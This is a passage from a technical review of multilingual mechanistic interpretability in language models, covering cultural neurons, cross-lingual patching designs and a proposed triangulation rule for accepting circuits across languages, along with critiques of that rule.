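These neurons do help the models predict the cultural texts, but calling them "pure" overstates how specific they are to culture. A neuron that narrowly misses the 1% cutoff for Danish stays in the culture group even if it responds to little except Danish. A neuron for slang or verse would also stay, because Wikipedia contains little of either. The German material includes Swiss German, so it mixes dialect with culture and Germany with Switzerland.

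Each culture is paired with only one language, and subtraction can't make up for the lack of a comparison across languages. If the neurons represent Danish culture, ablating them should also harm the model's answers to English questions about Danish customs and have little effect on how it handles Danish texts about Japan. Perplexity is also a poor measure of cultural knowledge because it can rise when the model predicts rhymes or spellings badly.

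Namazifard and Galke found no neuron that was pure for all six cultures and concluded that cultural representations are highly specific. Their method for selecting neurons makes this result almost inevitable, because a neuron that is equally active for every culture has the highest possible entropy and is therefore discarded. If the model had a common mechanism for selecting a culture, this search would probably miss it.

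### From a Japanese snack to a Korean one

In *CulTrace*, Yu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ask when a model settles on a culture. They gave three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters questions about ten cultures, varying the country but keeping every question in English. An earlier version of the paper, *Entangled in Representations*, appeared in August 2025 and used a different method.

For each layer, the researchers trained a second language model, the decoder, to describe activations in words. They inserted the first model's activations at the instruction "Answer with a single term" into the decoder and asked it what the first model was thinking about. They did not give the decoder the cultural question itself. From layer 6 onwards, its descriptions matched the first model's later explanations more closely than descriptions decoded from science questions did.

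Yu and colleagues found that the models identified the subject first, then the culture, then the answer. For a question about which snacks people eat at shopping malls in South Korea, the decoder's output mentioned a snack and its cultural significance at layer 8, Japan at layers 10 to 14, Korea at layer 18, and *hotteok*, the filled pancake the model gave as its answer, at layer 22. The models tended to identify less-represented cultures at later layers, often after passing through a neighbouring culture, a wider region or a default that varied between models.

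The common order is weak evidence that models select every culture in a similar way, because it describes the stages of processing and not the components that carry them out. The decoder can also add details that are not in the activations. If the activations at layer 10 contain only "snack" and "East Asia", a decoder trained to write fluent sentences might fill in "Japan". Removing the supposed Japanese signal and checking whether the model identifies Korea sooner would show whether the model really goes through Japan first.

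*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) examined knowledge of mythology in 18 open models and attributed their failures to suppression at the output. The earlier version of the study by Yu and colleagues had instead found less-documented cultures entangled with dominant ones inside the representation. The 2026 paper suggests that different tasks and measurements may explain the disagreement, and that both problems can exist in one model. Both are plausible, given that Llama 2 sometimes represented the right capital in its middle layers and then wrote the wrong one.

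### "The best dish is…"

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* includes a very small example. When given the opening "The best dish is…" in different languages, Llama 3.2 1B named a food that suited the language. The attribution graphs had the same pattern as those for other tasks, with shared features mostly in the middle layers.

This shows that the pattern can also appear when the answer changes with the language. It doesn't identify a mechanism for culture, because the prompt names no country. The model may have inferred a place from the language, or it may have chosen the food that most often follows those words in that language's texts. The paper reports no intervention specific to this prompt that would distinguish these explanations.

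### Two languages and two countries

There is much less causal evidence of transfer for culture than for grammar, where Boguraev and colleagues tested four models and up to 13 languages per construction. For culture, the evidence comes from steering in a single model, and the ablation experiment measured only perplexity. None of the studies above tests prompts about two countries in each of two languages. Veselovsky and colleagues come closest because they vary the country in English, but they have no Turkish prompts about Russia.

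A researcher needs at least four prompts to separate the language of a prompt from the culture it asks about. For example, a tortilla in Mexico is a flatbread, usually made from corn, and in Spain it is an omelette. The researcher can ask for the main ingredient of a tortilla in each country, once in English and once in Spanish.

| Language of the prompt | In Mexico | In Spain |
|---|---|---|
| English | corn | eggs |
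| Spanish | *maíz* | *huevos* |

Suppose a feature's activation is 1 on an English prompt about Mexico, 7 on an English prompt about Spain, 3 on a Spanish prompt about Mexico, and 9 on a Spanish prompt about Spain. Switching from Mexico to Spain adds 6 in either language, and switching from English to Spanish adds 2 for either country. A researcher who compared only the first and last prompts would find a difference of 8 and couldn't tell how much of it came from the country and how much from the language.

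Patching then tests what a component contributes. The researcher runs the English prompt about Mexico, which should give "corn", and replaces the component's output with the one it produced on each of the other prompts in turn. The table shows the expected answers.

| What the component carries | Patch from English, Spain | Patch from Spanish, Mexico | Patch from Spanish, Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
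| The country | eggs | corn | eggs |
| The output language | corn | *maíz* | *maíz* |
| Spanish as a cue for Spain | corn | eggs | eggs |
| The finished answer | eggs | *maíz* | *huevos* |

The first two columns distinguish a component that carries the country from one that treats Spanish as a sign of Spain, which the last column alone can't do. But a component that carries the idea of eggs, independent of language, would produce the same results as one that carries the country. To rule this out, the researcher can take the patch from a different question about Spain, such as the date of Mother's Day. If the tortilla answer still changes to "eggs", the component carries the country.

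The researcher can then learn a direction for the country from the English prompts and apply it to the Spanish ones. Testing whether the model uses the same mechanism for other cultures requires more pairs of countries, including pairs that share a language. Spanish prompts that don't name a country would show what the model assumes by default, but they have no single right answer.

A country is only a rough label for a culture. Many people in northern Mexico make their tortillas from wheat flour, so a model that answers "wheat" when asked about Mexican tortillas may be describing Sonora correctly. Researchers should therefore collect answers from people in several regions and communities, and accept more than one as correct. For norms, they should compare the model's probabilities with the spread of opinion in each group, because a patch that moves every answer to the majority view would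 remove real disagreement from the model's answers.

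## A proposed acceptance test for claims across languages

The patching experiment on tortillas works because some swaps should change the answer and others shouldn't. Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, turns this contrast into a general rule. Under triangulation, researchers accept a circuit only if removing it harms the behaviour and patching it transfers the behaviour. Both effects must also hold across versions of an input that share a meaning but differ in language, script or style. Researchers can use the rule to decide which circuits found by other methods support a claim about more than one language.

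### Causal abstraction and invariant prediction

Triangulation draws on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a complicated system. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already know everything about a neural network at the lowest level, because they can read every weight, but lack an account that people can understand and that still matches the network.

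For "The keys next to the counter", a simple algorithm might first record whether the subject is singular or plural, then choose "is" or "are". Changing the recorded value to singular changes the algorithm's answer to "is". If the algorithm describes the model correctly, patching the part of the model that holds this value should change the model's answer in the same way. The match is rarely perfect, so researchers average it over many interventions:

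score = share of interventions after which the model and the algorithm agree

Distributed alignment search looks for directions that maximize this score. But *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that agreement alone doesn't show where the network represents the value. Researchers also have to state which part of the network corresponds to which step of the algorithm.

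Long borrows a second idea, invariant causal prediction, from statistics. It holds that the relation between an effect and its causes should stay the same when the surroundings change, while other correlations may change. Suppose an attention head responds to a final *-s* on the subject. It would predict plural verbs well in English and Spanish, which both usually form plurals with *-s*, but not in Italian, where *ragazzo* ("boy") becomes *ragazzi*. Comparing only English and Spanish would not reveal that the head tracks spelling instead of grammatical number.

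*Towards Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, an earlier workshop abstract of the proposal, applied this idea more literally by requiring the circuit's internal state to predict the task score in the same way in every language. The later version instead requires the effects of interventions to be stable. Long notes that stability alone can't identify hidden causes, which is why the rule also needs interventions.

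### Building sets of equivalent sentences

Long's worked example is translation into French, where the model must choose between *il* ("he"), *elle* ("she") and *iel*, a newer gender-neutral pronoun. "Alex says they are tired" might become *Alex dit qu'iel est fatigué·e*.

The researcher first collects versions of the sentence in several languages, grouping together only those that have the same content and call for the same gender in French. "Alex says he is tired" therefore counts as having a different meaning, and the researcher keeps such sentences for the swaps that should change the answer.

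The task score M compares the inclusive form with the more likely of the two others, at the first token where the French sentence reveals a gender:

M = log P(inclusive) − log max(P(masculine), P(feminine))

If the model gives *iel* a probability of 0.6, *il* 0.2 and *elle* 0.1, then M is log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. If the English sentence has "he", the probabilities might be 0.05 for *iel* and 0.9 for *il*, which makes M about −2.9.

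The output is always French, so M measures the same thing for every source language, but this also limits what the test can show. A circuit that passes might control only a few French pronouns and fail on other words, as Thavarasa and Sukumar's directions for "dog" and "cat" failed on "fox" and "owl".

Before using the sentences, the researcher must check that they are equivalent. Long suggests simple programs to check properties such as names, and human annotators for harder cases and for languages with little data. The annotators should reach a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model can also act as judge, but if it belongs to the same family as the model under study, the two may make the same mistakes.

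Long adds a stress test, in which the researcher puts a sentence with the wrong meaning into the set and checks that the rule then rejects the circuit. The error has to affect the property that M measures. Replacing "Alex" with "Sam", for example, changes the meaning but should not affect the choice of pronoun, so the circuit could still pass.

### A circuit for each language and a map between them

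An automatic method then searches for a circuit in each source language separately. It ranks the connections between the words that indicate gender and the French pronoun, then prunes them to a circuit that alone reproduces M to within about 10%.

Long tests whether the English and Spanish circuits do the same job. They don't have to contain the same heads, and each language can have additional parts of its own. A pass is therefore evidence of causal transfer, but gives little evidence about how much the circuits overlap.

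Separate circuits make patching harder, because a value from a Spanish head may have no obvious counterpart in the English circuit. The sentences also differ in token count, which Schut and colleagues could handle only with rough rules for matching positions. Long's solution is a learned map that converts one circuit's activations into the form the other uses. The researcher fits the map on pairs of sentences with the same meaning and excludes these pairs from the final test.

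### Four interventions

| Intervention | What the researcher does | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Ablates the circuit | M falls by at least a set amount |
| Meaning swap | Patches the circuit from a sentence that calls for another gender | M moves in the predicted direction by at least a set amount |
| Same-meaning swap | Patches the circuit from an equivalent sentence in another language | M hardly changes |
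| Language-cue swap | Patches a separate circuit that identifies the language or script, and holds the candidate circuit fixed | M hardly changes |

For the meaning swap, the researcher might take the circuit's activations from the Spanish version of "Alex says they are tired", convert them with the map, and patch them into the English run with "he". If the circuit carries the required gender, M should rise from −2.9 towards 1.1. Long also limits how much the converted activations may differ from the values they replace, because extreme values could change the output for reasons unrelated to the circuit's normal function.

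The condition for removal needs a small correction. In the French example, a higher M means a stronger preference for inclusive forms, so removing a working circuit lowers M as expected for a sentence with "they". For a sentence with "he", M starts at −2.9, and removing the same circuit would raise it towards zero, which counts as a failure under the formula. Defining M so that higher values mean a stronger preference for the correct answer would solve this.

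The required change in M also needs to suit each language. Suppose a meaning swap must move M by at least 1 to pass. In English, the "he" and "they" versions are 4 apart, so a swap can pass by closing a quarter of the gap. If the model is less sure about Icelandic and the two versions are only 0.8 apart, a swap that closes the whole gap still fails. Dividing the change by the gap, as Gidi and colleagues did for verb endings, makes results comparable across languages.

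### Why one test is not enough

A circuit that has no effect on M always passes the same-meaning swap, because patching it from Spanish into English leaves M unchanged, which counts as success. It fails the other two tests, which require M to fall when the circuit is removed and to change when the circuit is patched from a sentence with another gender.

The language-cue swap doesn't help here, since it patches a different circuit. It can show that the model's choice depends on the source language, for instance if the model uses *iel* more readily when translating from Spanish. If the choice doesn't depend on the source language, the inert circuit passes this test too.

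The table shows the scores if each intervention makes up a quarter of the tests and the choice of pronoun doesn't depend on the source language.

| Circuit | Removal | Meaning swap | Same-meaning swap | Language-cue swap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the required gender | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 1.00 |
| Does nothing | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | 0.50 |
| Helps to write any French sentence | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | 0.75 |

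The last row is a problem for the method. A general-purpose circuit that carries no information about gender scores 0.75, and it would score 0.80 if one in five of its meaning swaps succeeded by chance. Long doesn't specify the proportions of the four interventions, and even the inert circuit would pass if the mixture included few removals and meaning swaps. Researchers could prevent this by requiring a minimum score on each intervention as well as in each language.

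### The lowest-scoring language decides

Every test counts as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The triangulation score for a language is the share of passes among the tests that intervene on sentences in that language:

T(language) = passes / tests

Long accepts the claim only if the lowest of these scores reaches a threshold, η.

Suppose η is 0.80 and a researcher tests translation into French from three languages. English scores 0.94, Spanish 0.91 and Chinese 0.58. The average is 0.81, so the claim that the three languages share a mechanism would pass a rule based on the average. It fails under triangulation because Chinese scores below η. The researcher can't then drop Chinese and claim a shared mechanism for English and Spanish, because the choice of languages would depend on the outcome. That narrower claim needs a test on new sentences.

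The separate test results may show why the claim fails in Chinese. Suppose the Chinese circuit passes 92% of removals, 20% of meaning swaps, 50% of same-meaning swaps and 70% of language-cue swaps, which averages to 0.58. The circuit evidently matters in Chinese, but patches into it often fail. The researcher can patch from one Chinese sentence into another, which requires no map. If those swaps succeed, the map from the other languages is probably wrong. If they also fail, the circuit may not carry the required gender.

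Long gives an uncertainty range for each score. With 100 tests, a Chinese score of 0.58 has a 95% interval of about 0.48 to 0.67, which is entirely below the 0.80 threshold, so chance is unlikely to explain the failure. A score of 0.82 would be harder to judge because its interval would extend below 0.80, and Long doesn't say whether the score itself or the lower end of its interval has to reach the threshold. The 100 tests may also be less informative than 100 independent ones if many of them use the same few sentences.

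A criterion based on the lowest score becomes harder to meet as the number of languages grows. Suppose a circuit has a true pass rate of 85% in each of 29 languages. With only 100 tests per language, at least one language would score below 80% by chance more than 80% of the time. A study of many languages therefore needs many more tests in each.

### Setting the threshold with placebo circuits

Long chooses η by running the tests on placebo circuits, which are either random or trained to predict surface properties such as the language. If the researcher is willing to accept 5% of placebos, η is the score that only 5% of them reach.

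The result depends heavily on which placebos are used. Most random circuits do almost nothing, so they would tend to score about 0.5 with equal proportions. A threshold just above that would pass the general-purpose circuit. Harder placebos would include components that the model needs for any French sentence.

Placebos should also match the candidate in size. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) compared discovered circuits for the English name task in GPT-2 small with random ones, after converting each circuit into a standard statement about which layers it uses and how widely it is spread. Across circuits of all sizes, the statements disagreed for 73% of pairs of discovered circuits and 68% of pairs of random ones, which made the discovery methods look worse than chance. Among circuits of the same size, they disagreed for 27% of discovered pairs and 42% of random pairs.

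### A protocol without results

Long's paper describes experiments but reports no results from them. It names three collections of sentences for translation or rewriting and six models with up to about 4 billion parameters, including versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial of the full procedure, so it is unknown how many published circuits would pass or how often the rule would reject a circuit that really is shared.

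The planned comparison with four existing methods would answer only part of this. Long proposes to compare how many circuits each method accepts and check whether triangulation rejects those that fail across languages. Triangulation rejects such circuits by definition. A more informative trial would use a small model in which researchers had built or trained a known mechanism, so that they could count correct and incorrect decisions.

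### When the map creates the transfer

The learned map is the most vulnerable part of the method. Researchers use similar maps to match a network with an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that such a map can match almost any network with any algorithm if it can take any form. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer retains full information about the input and can be set to produce any possible output.

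Their experiments used the name task, with an algorithm that records whether the giver is the first or the second name mentioned. With a flexible non-linear map, interventions on Pythia models succeeded up to 100% of the time, even in untrained models with random weights. These models can't have a mechanism for completing names, but their activations still contain information about the input. The map can extract the order of the names from the activations and then write in whatever values produce the desired answer.

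A map from Chinese to English could do the same. If the Chinese activations contain any trace of the pronoun, the map might compute the required gender itself and pass the result to the English circuit. The patch would then work even though the model never used the Chinese information that way. Same-meaning swaps do little to rule this out, because the researcher trains the map on exactly such pairs.

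The first of two good replies is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate or stretch the activations but not carry out arbitrary calculations on them. In the name task, linear maps came close to perfect success only in the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's own ability. This restriction may exclude few real findings. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers had found such representations in small networks.

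The second reply is to test the map on new material. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, it mostly failed. For the French example, the test sentences should contain names and verbs absent from the map's training data and, if possible, different gender-marking words.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that linear maps can mislead as well. They invented a nonsense rule for English, by which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are", and trained a slightly extended form of distributed alignment search to find it in Pythia-1B. The search found a way to make the verb's number depend on the subject's gender, although the model follows no such rule. The map had connected two unrelated directions in the model, one that separates men from women and one that controls the verb's number. Ordinary distributed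 alignment search was much less effective at this but still had some effect.

The same thing happened with a more plausible mechanism. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it should carry a one from the units to the tens. The researchers found two dimensions that seemed to hold this carried one, because replacing their values with those from "18 and 11", where there is nothing to carry, changed the answer from 91 to 81. Yet removing both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model probably doesn't rely on them, although other components may have compensated for the loss.

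Triangulation includes a removal test, which can expose transfer that the map has created. But Long removes the whole circuit, and the map may read only a small part of it. A Chinese circuit could be necessary for the model's behavior even if the map reads only a trace that the model doesn't use. Researchers should also remove just the directions that the map reads, and try to fit the same kind of map to a nonsense rule. If the nonsense rule transfers as well as the real one, the transfer is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

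Trying the patch without a map first is also worthwhile. Ferrando and Costa-jussà added their English number direction, unchanged, to Spanish runs, which supports the claim that both languages use the same direction. A patch that works only through a map supports the weaker claim that one can convert between the two representations.

### Missing categories and shifted meanings

Some languages don't express the property a researcher wants to test. Turkish uses *o* for both "he" and "she", so a direct translation of "She is tired" doesn't indicate which French pronoun the model should use. Including such sentences would make the Turkish score low regardless of the model's mechanism.

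A researcher can leave Turkish out and limit the claim to languages that mark gender in the pronoun. Another option is to add a word such as *kadın* ("woman"), which restores the gender information but tests whether the finding holds when that information comes from a noun instead of a pronoun. A third is to choose a broader property, such as which person the sentence is about, but that changes the claim. In each case, the researcher should report Turkish as untestable, not as a failure.

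Even when both languages have the category, a translation can alter the meaning slightly. Spanish *Está cansada* ("She is tired") omits the pronoun and marks gender on the adjective, and a translator might add the pronoun and so change the emphasis. Long acknowledges that poor sets of sentences can lead researchers to accept a false mechanism or reject a real one. The audit is the main defence against these errors, and it matters most in languages where good translators are hard to find. For many questions about culture, researchers can't hold the meaning fixed, so same-meaning swaps don't apply.

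### When several circuits pass

Long also accepts that more than one circuit may pass, so passing doesn't make a circuit *the* mechanism. Two circuits can both pass when they are successive stages of one route, for example if early heads detect the pronoun and later ones select the French form. Removing either would harm the translation, and patching either would transfer the gender.

Backup circuits create the opposite problem. If two circuits can each take over from the other, both fail the removal test even though together they produce the behaviour. Removing both at the same time would reveal this, but the researcher would need to know to look for the second circuit.

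Mahale measured how much the choice of circuit depends on the researcher's settings. Applying combinations of published settings to the name task in GPT-2 small produced 3,218 different circuits, and the median pair shared only 4% of its connections. The mean overlap was 14%, which is about 45 times the level expected by chance for circuits of typical size but still very low for one model, one task and one language. The two most common statements about the circuits were that the behaviour is in the early layers and that it is in the late layers.

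Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different connections often perform the same function, which would make such differences harmless. Mahale tested for this and found that the circuits were not interchangeable in function. Both findings come from small English models, so neither shows how often the problem arises elsewhere.

Researchers comparing languages should first measure how much the circuits they find vary within one language. If two reasonable searches for an English circuit produce circuits that share 4% of their connections, a 4% overlap between English and Spanish circuits is no evidence that the languages differ. Researchers could run triangulation on circuits from several discovery methods and report how many pass. If most do, the claim that the languages share a mechanism doesn't depend on any one circuit.

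### The evidence each claim needs

A pass applies only to the languages and interventions tested. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) makes this explicit in its definition, which requires an abstraction to hold in every environment in a stated set. A broader claim therefore requires testing more languages or interventions. Each row of the table adds to the requirements above it.

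| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| An English intervention works in Spanish | The model performs the task in both languages. The researcher fixes the intervention before testing it in Spanish, and compares its effect with that of control interventions. |
| These ten languages share a mechanism | All four interventions succeed in every language. Native speakers have checked the sentences in each. |
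| Languages that mark this category share it | The researcher chooses languages from several families and scripts in advance, and the result holds in languages that played no part in developing the test. |
| Languages in general share it | The property exists in every language. A representative sample of languages passes, in several models. |

*Competence* comes first, so researchers should report the model's accuracy in each language and not only remove the wrong answers.

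*Baselines* have to be specific to each pair of languages. Sun and colleagues compared written reasoning across languages and found that raw similarity scores have a different minimum and maximum for each pair, so they rescaled each pair separately. The same applies to circuits. The most useful upper baseline is how well an intervention transfers between two wordings of the same English sentence, because transfer between languages is unlikely to be better.

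*Effect sizes* show whether the transfer is large enough to matter. With enough sentences, an English intervention that closes 3% of the gap in Spanish could be statistically significant and still useless for correcting the model's Spanish. Overlap alone doesn't establish an effect, since most of the translation features that Nguyen and colleagues found in all four of their settings didn't consistently help the model translate.

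*Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a plan for a study of how efficiently models reason in different languages, is a good example of setting such standards in advance. To claim greater efficiency, the study must find a significant result and rule out a loss of more than 2 percentage points in accuracy. The plan repeats its descriptive analyses with one group left out at a time, which would show whether, say, a single language family is responsible for the result. It also forbids presenting results from a fixed list of languages as facts about language communities in general.

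*Varied families and scripts* are necessary because related languages don't provide independent evidence. Spanish, Portuguese and Italian share much of their grammar and vocabulary, so success in all three adds little to success in one. Including languages with similar grammars but different scripts, and languages with different grammars but the same script, would also help show whether grammar or script limits transfer.

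*Held-out languages* are hard to combine with Long's procedure because it searches for a new circuit and fits a new map in every language. The researcher should at least settle the thresholds, the discovery method and the type of map before looking at the held-out languages. A stricter test would apply the English intervention to those languages without fitting anything to them.

*Native-speaker checks* should cover whether sentences sound natural as well as whether they are translated correctly. A circuit found on grammatical but stilted sentences may not be the one the model uses for ordinary text. Speakers can also point out when their language usually expresses the property in another way.

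The claim about languages in general needs to be tested on far more languages than any causal experiment has used so far. If a researcher picks 20 languages at random and all of them pass, up to 14% of languages could still fail, at the usual 95% confidence level. Reducing that figure to 5% would take 59 languages, all passing, and more if some of them are related. The researcher could sample only from languages that the model handles well, so the result would not apply to the thousands of others that people speak.
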